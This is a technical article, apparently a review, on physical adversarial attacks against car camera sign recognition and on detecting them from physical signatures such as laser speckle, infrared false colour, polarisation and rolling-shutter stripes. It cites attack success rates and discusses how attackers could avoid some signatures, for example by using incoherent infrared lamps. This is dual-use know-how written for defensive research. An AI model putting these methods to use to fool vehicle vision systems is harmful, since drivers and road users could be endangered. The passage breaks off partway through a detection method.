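# Detecting Physical Adversarial Attacks on Cameras from the Physics of the Attack

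## How light carries an attack into a camera

A physical adversarial attack is a change made to a real scene so that a computer vision model misreads it. The model is usually a deep neural network, a program that has learned from many example images to attach labels such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian" to what a camera records. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) traces the field to a 2014 finding that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can cause such networks to make errors. A physical attack alters the light that reaches the lens, whereas a digital attack alters the image after the camera has produced it. A physical attack therefore needs an attack medium, such as laser light, projected light, a screen or a printed patch, to carry the change into the scene. The resulting change in the camera's image is called the perturbation.

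Many defences check whether the perturbation makes the picture look odd. Others look for a physical signature, a measurable trace that the attack medium leaves because of how it works, regardless of the pattern it carries. Whether a signature exists, and whether a given camera can record it, depends on the path light takes from its source to a pixel.

### A stop sign that only the camera misreads

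Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, shone an infrared laser at real aluminium stop signs. People cannot see infrared light, so a driver would see an ordinary stop sign. The cameras in the experiment had no infrared filter, so they recorded a coloured blotch on the sign. Recognition software then mistook the sign for a different one or failed to detect it. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases indoors with everything stationary, and in at least 80.5% outdoors with the camera in a slowly moving car. Cars generally do not show drivers what their cameras record, so a driver could not easily tell the attack from an ordinary malfunction.

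The case meets the three conditions that *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) sets for an adversarial attack: the model's output is correct for the unaltered scene, its output is wrong for the altered scene, and a person interprets both scenes correctly.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a pipeline in which sensors first capture the car's surroundings. Software then filters, synchronises and calibrates the raw data, and learned models detect, classify and track objects before passing the results to planning and control. For traffic signs, designers choose between two arrangements. A single-stage detector draws a box around the sign and classifies it in one pass, which takes little compute but becomes less accurate when the system has to distinguish hundreds of sign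 types. In a two-stage system, one network finds anything that looks like a sign and crops the image to it, and a second network classifies the sign.

Either kind of detector gives each box a confidence score and discards boxes that score below a threshold. *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2024) used a detector with a default threshold of 0.4. At that threshold, an attacker can hide a sign just by lowering its score from 0.5 to 0.3. Researchers call this a hiding attack. In an appearing attack, the detector reports a sign where there is none, and in a misclassification attack, it finds the sign but labels it incorrectly.

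Sign recognition is common in ordinary cars as well as in self-driving ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least 13 have camera-based sign recognition (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*).

### An equation for the pixel

A colour camera stores three values for each point of the image, one each for red, green and blue. Each value depends on the light falling on the surface, how much of that light the surface reflects, and how strongly the sensor responds. These three factors vary with wavelength, which is the distance between successive crests of a light wave. People perceive different wavelengths as different colours. Visible wavelengths run from roughly 400 to 760 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre).

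Rota, Cogo and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction*, write the value in each channel as the product of these three quantities, added up over all wavelengths. Splitting the incoming light into the part that was there anyway and the part that an attacker adds gives

$$I_k(x) = \sum_{\lambda} R(x,\lambda)\,\bigl[A(x,\lambda) + L(x,\lambda)\bigr]\,S_k(\lambda)$$

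Here $I_k(x)$ is the value in channel $k$ (red, green or blue) at image point $x$, and $\lambda$ is wavelength. $R$ is the surface's reflectance, the fraction of light it reflects. $A$ is the ambient light, from the sun, street lamps or headlights. $L$ is the attacker's light, and $S_k$ is the sensitivity of channel $k$.

The attacker's light $L$ cannot be negative, so it can only brighten a point. To darken a point, the attacker has to cast a shadow, which lowers $A$, or change the surface. Because $R$ multiplies $L$, a surface that absorbs a wavelength also absorbs the attacker's light at that wavelength.

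Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, built a projector attack on the same split. Their model calculates the recorded colour at each point by multiplying the projector's output by a 3-by-3 matrix, which accounts for reflectance and sensitivity, and adding an offset for the ambient light. Using this model, they got a classifier to label a real metal stop sign "Speed 30". They also used it to identify where the attack fails. It fails on a bright red shirt because the red channel is already close to its maximum, and on an apple because the surface is shiny. They concluded that such an attack cannot go unnoticed, since a projector that is switched on adds some light everywhere it points, and the pattern must still work after losses in the projector and the scene. This is encouraging for a defender, but it means only that the attack is measurable in principle,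 and a given camera may not detect it.

The camera processes the summed light before storing it as an image. *VIPA* (2026), a later projector study, applies a tone curve to the combined reflected and ambient light, then clips the result to the permitted range. *Comprehensive Modeling of Camera Spectral and Color Behavior* (2025) adds a step that fits the colours into the range the output format can hold. Clipping limits the colour evidence available to a detector. Where the attacker's light pushes all three colour channels to their maximum, the differences between them disappear, and colour evidence survives only around the edge of the bright area.

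The colour correction methods that Rota and colleagues consider assume that one light source covers the whole scene, and they apply a single correction to every pixel. If a second source lights only the sign, that assumption fails, and the second source's colour cast tends to remain in the finished picture.

### Which term each medium changes

Wei and colleagues coined "adversarial medium" for the object that carries a perturbation, and sort attacks by whether the attacker intervenes at the object, at the camera, or in the space between. Sorting attacks by the term of the equation they affect is more useful for detection, because each term has its own measurable properties.

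| Attack medium | Change in the equation | Property that may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, sticker or poster | Replaces $R$ on part of the object | Material differs from the surface around it |
| Retroreflective patch | Raises $R$, but only for light that comes from near the camera | Brightness depends on the headlights |
| Laser | Adds $L$ in a very narrow band of wavelengths | Coherence, and colour if infrared |
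| Infrared lamp or LED | Adds $L$ beyond the visible range | Colour that no visible paint or lamp explains |
| Projector | Adds a patterned, visible $L$ | Extra light on top of the scene's own |
| Flickering lamp | Makes the light vary during a single image | Change over time |
| Screen or LED display | Puts its own emission in place of $R(A+L)$ | Light that does not follow the ambient light |
| Mirror or shadow | Raises or lowers $A$ on part of the scene | Brightness at odds with the surroundings |

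A patch is the simplest medium and the hardest to detect from its light, because it only reflects the light already there. A projector leaves the sign untouched and works only while it is on. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) used a projector to change a stop sign's appearance so that object detectors missed it, and they stressed that such a perturbation can be short-lived. Defenders may find nothing at the scene afterwards.

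Screens emit their own light and so do not depend on reflecting it. A screen that shows a pedestrian or a speed limit creates a phantom, a displayed or projected picture that a vision system mistakes for the real object. Gupta and Passerone describe phantoms that make a car brake suddenly or exceed the speed limit. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a rotating strip of infrared LEDs in front of a sign. This setup somewhat combines emission and reflection, because the display covers part of the sign with its own light and lets the rest show through.

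Mirror attacks are hard to detect from the spectrum of the light. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror caused a classifier to misread a 30 km/h sign as 80. The reflected light had almost the same mix of wavelengths as the daylight already on the sign, so only its position and intensity were unusual.

### What the simple sum leaves out

The equation describes light only by its energy at each wavelength. Several of the signatures that detectors use depend on properties of light that it leaves out.

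Light is coherent when its waves keep a fixed phase relation, meaning their crests stay in step, as in a laser beam. Sunlight and LED light are largely incoherent, so their contributions simply add up, as the equation assumes. But when coherent waves bounce off a rough surface, they reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, which produces a grainy pattern called speckle.

Polarisation describes the direction in which a light wave vibrates, at right angles to its travel. In direct sunlight the directions are mixed. The degree of linear polarisation is the share of light that vibrates in a single direction, from 0 for a complete mixture to 1 for a single direction. A defender can measure it by turning a polarising filter in front of a sensor and comparing the brightest reading with the darkest:

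$$P = \frac{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} + I_{\min}}$$

An ordinary colour camera has no such filter and records the same value for polarised and unpolarised light of equal strength.

Direction matters as well. Tsuruoka and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reflection:

- Diffuse reflection scatters light in many directions, as matte paint does.
- Specular reflection sends it off at the angle at which it arrived, as a mirror does.
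- Retroreflection sends it back towards its source, as road signs do with headlights.

The simple sum holds for matte surfaces, an assumption that *Spectrum Aware Illumination Estimation Using Multispectral Image* (2026) makes explicit. For shiny surfaces, *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) adds a surface reflection term to the product of light, reflectance and sensitivity. The added term has no reflectance factor, so a specular highlight shows the colour of the light source largely unmixed with the colour of the object. Under a white lamp, for example, the highlight on a red car is white.

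A patch of retroreflective tape in the same colour as a sign is inconspicuous by day but lights up in the headlights of an approaching car, mainly for viewers close to those headlights. The tape is hard to detect at night because harmless signs are retroreflective too, so a bright return is normal. A detector has to look for an uneven return.

Time is the remaining omission. A sensor collects light over an exposure time $T$, which may be a small fraction of a millisecond in sunshine and many milliseconds at night. Most small cameras also use a rolling shutter, a design that exposes image rows one after another. If row $y$ starts at time $t_y$, the sum becomes

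$$I_k(x,y) = \sum_{\lambda} S_k(\lambda)\int_{t_y}^{t_y+T} R(x,y,\lambda)\,\bigl[A(x,y,\lambda,t) + L(x,y,\lambda,t)\bigr]\,dt$$

where $x$ now counts position along the row. Under steady light every row gathers the same amount. Under light that flickers quickly, one row may catch a bright moment and the next a dark one, and the image shows stripes that a person at the roadside does not see. A long exposure averages the flicker away. The same arithmetic limits the rotating LED display of Kühr and colleagues: the camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one full rotation, which restricts the attack, for typical cameras, to dawn and night. Exposure time is thus something a defender should log with every image, since it determines which time-varying traces the image could contain.

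### Why some car cameras record infrared

The silicon sensors in ordinary cameras respond to near-infrared light, the band just beyond red. Kühr and colleagues put the relevant range at 780 to 1,000 nm, with a local peak in sensitivity at roughly 800 to 900 nm. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, but Li, Moreau and Ibañez-Guzmán (2022) note in *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* that these filters also let near-infrared through. The sensor counts photons without recording their wavelength, so it treats infrared that passes through a filter as light of that filter's colour. This error is called false colour.

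As an invented example, suppose the white lettering on a sign reflects 80% of all light, including infrared, and daylight delivers 100 units to each channel. All three channels read 80, which makes the lettering grey. An attacker then adds 100 units of infrared, to which the red and blue channels respond at half strength and the green channel at 30%. Red and blue rise by 40 to 120, green rises by 24 to 104, and the lettering turns magenta. The channels' relative responses to infrared vary between real sensors, so the same source can look red, purple, magenta or even orange depending on the camera.

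Most colour cameras avoid this with an infrared cut filter, which keeps near-infrared from the sensor. Sunlight contains plenty of infrared, so a camera without the filter produces strange colours in daylight, according to the University of North Carolina's *Purpose of IR Filter in Color Cameras*. FLIR's *Infrared Cut-Off Filters* describes a filter that passes more than 85% of light between 420 and 650 nm, half at 680 nm, and less than 3% from 750 to 1,100 nm. In the invented example, a 3% leak would add about one unit to each channel instead of 24 to 40.

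Carmakers nevertheless have reasons to omit the filter. It adds cost, weakens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025). The paper names the Tesla Model 3 as a car without the filter, and Mobileye and Mercedes as makers of sensing systems that remain sensitive to near-infrared. Sato and colleagues point out that manufacturers seldom disclose such details, so it is hard to say how common this is across the industry. For the Tesla, they rely on an earlier attack study, *I Can See the Light* by Wang et al. (2021).

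The attacks on signs concern ordinary forward-facing colour cameras that lack an infrared-blocking filter, not dedicated near-infrared cameras. The dedicated cameras usually have their own infrared lamps, and *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) describes them as the standard choice for watching drivers inside the cabin, while their use outside the car is still being researched. Anyone assessing a particular vehicle should measure its camera's response to infrared rather than infer it from the brand.

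### What the attacker controls

The usual threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, lets the attacker change the scene by placing a patch, aiming a lamp or setting up a screen. The attacker has no access to the camera's internals, and so cannot change its firmware, read its images as the camera passes or edit them afterwards.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Sato and colleagues let the attacker buy a similar camera and query the recognition model for labels and confidence scores, without seeing its internal parameters. Zimmer and colleagues assume much the same. Kühr and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but knows that the camera lacks an infrared cut filter, and Tsuruoka and colleagues add knowledge of the victim's headlights. Wang, Xie and colleagues assume the least knowledge: the attacker prepares the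 perturbation on a publicly available model and hopes that it also works on the one in the car. These assumptions concern the recognition model. An adaptive attacker is stronger because they also know the detector and design the attack to pass it.

This model does not cover blinding the camera with a strong light, which makes the whole image unusable. The attacks discussed here leave most of the image intact and change the vision system's output for one object.

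### Three rates

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images or frames that the vision model gets wrong. It needs a baseline, because models also make errors when there is no attack. At seven metres, Tsuruoka and colleagues' physical patch had a success rate of 50%, but the detector already missed 45% of unaltered signs at that distance, so the patch may have added very little. Kühr and colleagues ran a cleaner control by leaving their display in place and spinning with its LEDs off. In most settings the models then made few or no errors, so the light itself caused the failures.

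An attack's success rate per frame can also be a poor guide to its effect on the car. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tested patch attacks on four commercial car models, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method and car had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%. One likely cause is that commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. A hiding attack then has to succeed every time the system could detect the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If a system had ten independent chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would succeed overall only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). An appearing attack that works just 10% of the time at each chance would succeed 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Real frames are not independent, so these figures are only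 indicative, but hiding attacks are still at a disadvantage.

The other two rates describe the detector. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless scenes that it flags. In a proof-of-concept test, Sato and colleagues' proposed detector had a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. Kühr and colleagues instead report a true negative rate, the share of harmless images that the detector does not flag. Their 99.97% for the stop sign is equivalent to a false positive rate of 0.03%.

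## Choosing which physical signature to look for

Anyone building a detector first has to choose which signature to look for. That choice determines what hardware the camera needs and which harmless scenes will cause false alarms, and it affects how long the detector stays useful once attackers learn about it.

### Three kinds of detector

Some detectors search the ordinary camera image for one effect that physics predicts the attacker's light will produce. Sato and colleagues looked for laser speckle, and Kühr and colleagues looked for the false colour of infrared LEDs. What these detectors look for is new, but they use the same pixels as any other image-based defence and take no extra measurements of the light. On the sensor that Kühr and colleagues used, infrared light leaves more very bright red and blue pixels than green ones around an overexposed spot, whatever shape the attacker displays.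 This effect differs between sensors, so the defender has to calibrate the check for each one.

Other defences add a filter or a sensor. *Laser Shield* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) puts a rotating polarising filter in front of the lens. Laser light usually vibrates in a single direction, unlike most everyday light, so at the right angle the filter blocks much of the laser light while letting light from the sign through. Like an infrared cut filter, it removes the attack without raising an alarm. A designer could use such a filter to raise an alarm by comparing filtered and unfiltered views of the same scene.

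Kühr and colleagues tested an infrared cut filter and a false-colour check against their rotating infrared display. Two classifiers misread every test image without the filter on the sensor and read every one correctly with it. The false-colour check, which needs no filter, flagged between 55% and 99% of attacked images depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless images. The filter was more reliable, but fitting one to cars already on the road may not be feasible.

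In active probing, the defender sends out known light and checks how the scene responds. *Face Flashing* (2018) describes a login check that distinguishes a real face from a screen showing one. It lights the face with a random sequence of images and examines the reflections. Because the sequence is random, an attacker cannot prepare the right response in advance. For example, if each flash had one of four equally likely colours, an attacker would have about a one in a million chance of guessing ten in a row. Active probing is harder with road signs than with faces because the defender's light has to travel tens of metres and compete with daylight.

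### What each medium leaves behind

| Attack medium | Signature | Measurement that shows it | Harmless lookalikes | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared laser | Speckle and false colour | Fine grain inside an oddly coloured area | Rough or dirty surfaces, image noise | None if the camera lacks an infrared cut filter |
| Visible laser | Strong linear polarisation | Brightness change as a polarising filter turns | Glare from glass or wet roads | Polarising filter or polarisation sensor |
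| Infrared lamp or LED | False colour | Balance of red, green and blue around bright areas | Security-camera lamps, magenta objects | None if the camera lacks an infrared cut filter |
| Flickering lamp | Stripes across image rows | Regular brightness changes from row to row | Mains-powered lamps, LED signs | None with a rolling shutter |
| Projector | Added brightness | Light on the object that its surroundings do not share | Headlights, street lamps, patches of sun | None, or a lamp for active probing |
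| Screen | Light that does not follow the ambient light | Response to a known change in lighting | Electronic speed-limit signs, billboards | Controllable lamp |
| Printed patch | Different surface material | Reflectance or polarisation compared with the area around it | Repairs, dirt, ordinary stickers | Multispectral or polarisation camera |
| Retroreflective patch | Uneven return of headlight | Images under different headlight settings | Worn or partly replaced sign sheeting | Control of the headlights |

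Some lookalikes resemble an attack so closely that the signature alone cannot distinguish them. An electronic speed-limit sign, for example, is a screen that displays a genuine speed limit, so detecting a screen is not enough to establish an attack. An entry of "None" in the last column also applies only if the signature is still present in the camera's images. Heavy compression can smooth away fine grain before the image reaches a speckle detector.

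### Can the attacker do without it?

A good signature comes, above all, from a property that the attack needs. If attackers can remove that property with little disadvantage, the detector will catch only those who don't know about it. Removing the property might lower the attack's success rate, shorten its range, require more elaborate equipment or make the attack easier to notice.

Coherence does poorly on this test. Sato and colleagues chose a laser because its narrow beam let them place a small, intense spot on a sign from up to 25 metres away. Zimmer and colleagues projected a pattern with an ordinary infrared lamp, whose incoherent light produces no strong speckle. Their attack succeeded in 70% to 100% of outdoor trials with a stationary camera, depending on the intended error. The light falling on the sign was about 1,000 lux, close to the 982 lux in Sato and colleagues' daytime tests.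 Giving up coherence therefore reduced the attacker's range, since the lamp stood much nearer the sign, but apparently did not prevent the attack from working by day. Neither group tested direct sunshine, which usually exceeds 100,000 lux. Zimmer and colleagues could not run the speckle detector on their images because they had no access to its code, so the conclusion that it would miss their attack is based on physics rather than a measurement.

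Whether an attacker needs infrared depends on whether people are likely to see the attack. Infrared is invisible to people, but the attacker cannot choose the false colour, because the sensor determines it. Kühr and colleagues also built a visible-light version of their display. With three of its colours, the attack on a stop sign succeeded in every test image at all four distances, while other colours often failed. Visible light also passes through an infrared cut filter. However, passers-by can see it, which may deter an attacker on a busy street but matters less on an empty road at night.

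An attacker can give up polarisation even more easily, because an ordinary camera does not record it and the perturbation does not depend on it. The threat model of Zhang and colleagues lets the attacker choose the laser's colour, intensity and direction, but not its polarisation, which is the one property their filter relies on. An attacker might also be able to imitate the polarisation of harmless light. *Fooling Polarization-based Vision using Locally Controllable Polarizing Projection* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted a commercial projector to control polarisation separately in different parts of a scene, and used it to fool algorithms that find glass or estimate an object's shape from polarised light. Those algorithms are not attack detectors, but the work shows that an attacker can control polarisation as well as remove it.

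Flicker is a much better signature, at least for attacks that rely on it. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that lights signs with an LED that changes too fast for people to notice. People stop seeing flicker somewhere between 50 and 90 changes a second, but a rolling shutter turns faster changes into coloured stripes. These stripes cause the misclassification and also give a detector something to look for. Lengthening the exposure to 1/250 of a second blurred them together, and the version of the attack that aims for a particular wrong label then failed at every distance. Without flicker, the attacker would have only a steady lamp and would need to project a pattern that people can see. Flicker is therefore hard to remove from this attack, but looking for it doesn't help against a steady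 laser or projector.

Added brightness is the hardest property for an attacker using a projector, laser or lamp to avoid, since these devices can only add light. In the projector attack of Gnanasambandam and colleagues, the adversarial pattern varies around a uniform level of projected light, so a spot looks darker only because the rest is lit more. Headlights, street lamps and gaps between clouds also add light, so brightness alone would flag many harmless scenes. A signature has to distinguish attacks from such scenes as well as appear in every attack. Brightness is more useful when the defender knows how the object should look under the current lighting.

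### Why not just look for a suspicious patch?

A defence that worked against any local change in the image would spare the defender this choice. Sato and colleagues tested the method they considered the state of the art, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, designed to protect image classifiers against patches of unknown position and content. It works by covering parts of the image:

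1. Cover one region at a time, using a set of masks in which at least one will hide the whole patch wherever it is. Classify each masked image, and accept the label if all the answers agree.
2. If they disagree, take each minority answer in turn. Keep the mask that produced it and add every second mask from the set, one at a time. Accept the minority answer if all the two-mask images give that same label.
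3. If no minority answer passes, accept the majority answer.

The second step uses a difference between clean and attacked images to check whether the first mask hid the patch. If it did, adding a second mask should not change the answer. If it didn't, one of the second masks will hide the patch, and the answers will usually differ.

The method also has a mathematical guarantee. If a classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch up to the assumed size can make PatchCleanser mislabel that image, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. An image that meets this condition is called certified. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% accuracy on clean images and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

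Sato and colleagues ran PatchCleanser on 20 scenarios with simulated infrared laser spots on stop and speed-limit signs. The simulated camera stood two metres from the sign, at two sideways positions, and each spot was about 10 pixels across. PatchCleanser needs an estimate of the patch size, so they tried 9 pixels, which matches the 2% setting above, and 12 pixels, which covers the spot.

| Average result | Unaltered signs | Attacked signs |
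|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, no defence | 95% | 29% |
| Correct labels, 9-pixel setting | 82% | 4% |
| Correct labels, 12-pixel setting | 66% | 4% |
| Wrong labels certified, 9-pixel setting | 13% | 54% |
| Wrong labels certified, 12-pixel setting | 29% | 71% |

Averaged over unaltered and attacked signs, PatchCleanser certified a wrong label in 33.5% of cases at the smaller setting and 50% at the larger.

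The drop in average accuracy under attack from 29% to 4% came entirely from one of the four pairings of classifier and sign. In that pairing, the laser spot was too small to fool the classifier, which read every stop sign correctly until PatchCleanser's masks reduced its accuracy to zero. In the other three, PatchCleanser left accuracy unchanged at 15%, 0% and 0%.

PatchCleanser relies on a classifier recognising an object with part of it hidden. A dog remains recognisable when a square covers its ear, but a sign's meaning may depend on a few strokes. Hiding the left side of the 3 can make a 35 mph sign look like an 85 mph sign. In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled all 36 doubly masked images of a stop sign "Yield". Because the labels agreed, the method would not reject them.

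These wrong certifications are consistent with the theorem, because Xiang and colleagues specify that certification requires the true label and do not promise a correct answer for every image a deployed system meets. The condition for the guarantee rarely held for traffic signs. PatchCleanser correctly certified 16% of unaltered signs at the smaller setting and none at the larger. The test was small and used simulated spots and classifiers with inputs of only 60 by 60 pixels. Larger models trained on partly covered signs might do better, but they could not recover a digit that a mask hides completely.

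The need to know the patch size is another problem, because an attacker can enlarge an invisible infrared spot without making it more noticeable to people. Zimmer and colleagues' lamp affects the entire sign, so a mask big enough to remove the perturbation would also remove the sign.

Other general defences reduced the success of that lamp attack but did not stop it. In digital tests by Zimmer and colleagues, smoothing the image lowered the success rate from about 95% to 62% or 68%, depending on the method, and training the classifier on attacked images lowered it to 63%. They also considered defences that look for labels changing from one video frame to the next, but did not test them. Such a defence would have few changes to detect in one of their driving videos, where the model gave the same wrong label in all but one of 163 frames.

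### What image-only methods still offer

These failures do not rule out image-only methods, which have two practical advantages. They need no new hardware, so a manufacturer can add them to existing cars through a software update. They may also cover several media, whereas a signature detector covers only the media that leave the signature it looks for. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists 65 physical attacks and labels eight of them as light-based. Most of the others use patches, stickers or clothing, all of which a speckle detector would miss.

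*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang et al., 2026) takes the broader approach. Its method uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into fine, medium and coarse detail while recording where each detail lies. Adversarial patches and adversarial clothing patterns both showed stronger detail than ordinary image regions at five of the six scales examined. The method blurs regions that exceed a threshold at any scale, then passes the image to an object detector trained on attacked images. Against patterns designed specifically to defeat it, this combination beat earlier defences by 21.73% in average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds objects.

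That result covers two different ways of placing a printed pattern, and it includes the informed attackers that many defence papers leave out. But it concerns detecting people and does not cover traffic signs or projected light. A smooth, coloured spot from an infrared lamp may add little detail at any scale except around its edge. Bold but harmless clothing can also contain strong detail, so the method could mistake it for an attack.

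Image-only detectors can also focus on light. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) combines statistical and geometric features to recognise laser streaks and spots in ordinary images. Colour analysis and simple filters were enough for the obvious cases, but fainter ones needed the geometric features. The system reached more than 90% accuracy on a compact computer. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so we can't tell from this figure how often the system would interrupt a normal drive. *Laser Guard* (Chi and Msahli, 2025) also addresses laser beams and spots on traffic signs.

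A vehicle could run a broad image-only method alongside a detector for the signature most relevant to its camera. This would cover more media but also raise more false alarms. If two detectors each flagged 1% of harmless scenes independently, a system that reacted to either would flag almost 2%.

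## Detecting infrared laser light by its speckle and false colour

In an unfiltered camera's image, a spot of infrared laser light on a road sign differs from paint in its false colour and the fine grain of its speckle. Sato and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for both together, since orange paint can have the same colour and a dirty sign can have a similar grain.

### How a rough sign makes speckle

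Even a sign that feels smooth has bumps and hollows about the size of a wavelength of light, which is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Light that reflects from a hollow travels slightly further than light from a bump. Each point in the camera's image collects waves from a small area of the sign with many bumps and hollows, so the waves arrive out of step by random amounts. They may reinforce each other and make the point bright, or cancel and make it dark. Neighbouring points collect light from slightly different areas, so the brightness varies randomly from point to point.

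A laser's speckle pattern stays still as long as the laser, sign and camera do. The waves in sunlight shift relative to each other so quickly that their patterns average out long before an exposure ends.

Ahmad, Jayakumar and Ahluwalia (2021), in *Demystifying speckle field quantitative phase microscopy*, write the combined wave at one point as

$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k e^{i\phi_k}$$

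where $N$ is the number of waves, $a_k$ is the strength of wave $k$, and $\phi_k$ is its random phase. This is like laying arrows end to end, each pointing in a random direction, and measuring how far the last one ends up from the start. The camera records the intensity, $I = |A|^2$. If there are many waves and they all vibrate in the same direction, the chance that a point is brighter than $I$ is $e^{-I/\langle I\rangle}$, where $\langle I\rangle$ is the average intensity. About 63% of points are then darker than average, while 5% are more than three times as bright as the average.

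Speckle contrast measures how strong the grain is. It is the standard deviation of the intensity divided by the mean:

$$C = \frac{\sigma_I}{\langle I\rangle}$$

For the ideal pattern above, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the contrast is 1. Evenly lit plain paint has a contrast close to 0.

### How large the grains are on the sensor

The camera's lens sets the size of the grains in the image. Ahmad and colleagues give the average as

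$$d \approx 1.22\,(1+M)\,\lambda F$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $F$ is the f-number, the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening. $M$ is the magnification, the size of the image on the sensor relative to the object. For a sign 10 metres from a 6 mm lens, $M$ is about 0.0006, so a designer can ignore it.

Infrared light at 850 nm and a lens at f/2 give

$$d \approx 1.22 \times 0.85\ \mu\text{m} \times 2 \approx 2.1\ \mu\text{m}$$

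On a sensor with pixels 3 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) wide, the speckle grains are smaller than the pixels, so each pixel mixes light from several grains. The 780 nm laser that Sato and colleagues used would give grains of 1.9 µm through the same lens.

Some papers, such as *Programmable scanning diffuse speckle contrast imaging of cerebral blood flow*, use a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.22. The smaller factor gives roughly the distance from the centre of a grain to its dark edge, and the larger one gives the full width. With the larger factor, the grains in the example are 4.1 µm wide. Grain sizes from different calculations can be compared directly only if the calculations use the same factor.

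*Optimizing the precision of laser speckle contrast imaging* (González Olmos, Zilpelwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that contrast reaches its maximum only when speckle grains are more than twice as wide as pixels. By the 1.22 formula, the lens in the example would have to be stopped down to about f/5.8 and would then admit roughly an eighth as much light, a large loss for a car camera that has to work at night.

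For a distant sign, the grain size given by the formula does not depend on distance. As a car moves away, the sign shrinks in the image but the grains stay the same size, so fewer of them fit on the sign.

### What weakens the grain

If a pixel adds up $N$ independent speckle patterns of equal brightness, the speckle contrast falls to $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its original value. Sato and colleagues encountered this effect while simulating their attack. Averaging photographs of other laser spots cancelled the speckle, so they could not use the average to estimate how an intermediate spot would look.

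Waves that vibrate at right angles to each other do not interfere, so a surface that scrambles the laser's polarisation produces two independent speckle patterns on top of each other. This limits the speckle contrast to at most $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

Each pixel also averages the speckle across its area, which lowers the contrast. A 3 µm pixel has about 2.1 times the area of a 2.1 µm grain, so simply counting grains per pixel gives a contrast of about 0.7. A standard calculation that also accounts for grains straddling pixel borders gives about 0.5.

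Ordinary light reduces the speckle's contrast. If a spot receives equal amounts of laser light and daylight, the variation stays the same as with the laser alone but the mean doubles, so the contrast halves. In Sato and colleagues' indoor measurements, the laser changed pixel values less as the room got brighter.

Camera movement during an exposure reduces the speckle's contrast by averaging different patterns together. When the lens moves sideways by the width of its opening, it collects an entirely different part of the scattered light, which forms a new pattern. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a sign that stands 2 metres to one side, and its camera has a 6 mm lens at f/2 and an exposure of 10 milliseconds. At 13 km/h the camera travels 36 mm during the exposure, about 7 mm of it across the line of sight. The lens opening is 3 mm wide, so the exposure averages roughly 2.4 patterns and keeps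 about 65% of the contrast. At 100 km/h it averages about 18 patterns and keeps less than a quarter. A daytime exposure of well under a millisecond would avoid most of this loss.

*Enhancing laser speckle reduction by decreasing the pitch of a chiral nematic* confirmed the square-root rule in the laboratory, using a liquid crystal to keep changing a laser's speckle pattern. The contrast fell with the square root of the exposure time.

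These effects multiply. For the invented case of a slow car at dusk:

| Effect | Share of contrast kept | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal speckle | | 1.00 |
| Sign scrambles the polarisation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 µm pixels | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Laser supplies half the light | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Car moves at 13 km/h | 0.65 | 0.12 |

In an area with an average pixel value of 150 out of 255, a contrast of 0.12 makes pixels vary by about 17 levels, which should stand out from sensor noise in a decent image. At 100 km/h, the contrast would be about 0.04 and the variation only 6 levels, which noise at night could easily match. This estimate leaves out the tone curve and any smoothing inside the camera.

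Almost every colour camera applies one such smoothing step. Each pixel measures only red, green or blue, and the camera fills in the two missing values from neighbouring pixels. When speckle grains are about one pixel wide, this mixes light from different grains. A detector that reads the raw sensor values avoids this mixing.

### From an image to an alarm

Sato and colleagues' method has four steps:

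1. **Crop the sign.** A sign recognition model draws a box around the sign, and the detector analyses only the area inside it.
2. **Keep the suspicious colours.** A colour mask removes every pixel whose colour does not match what infrared looks like on this sensor.
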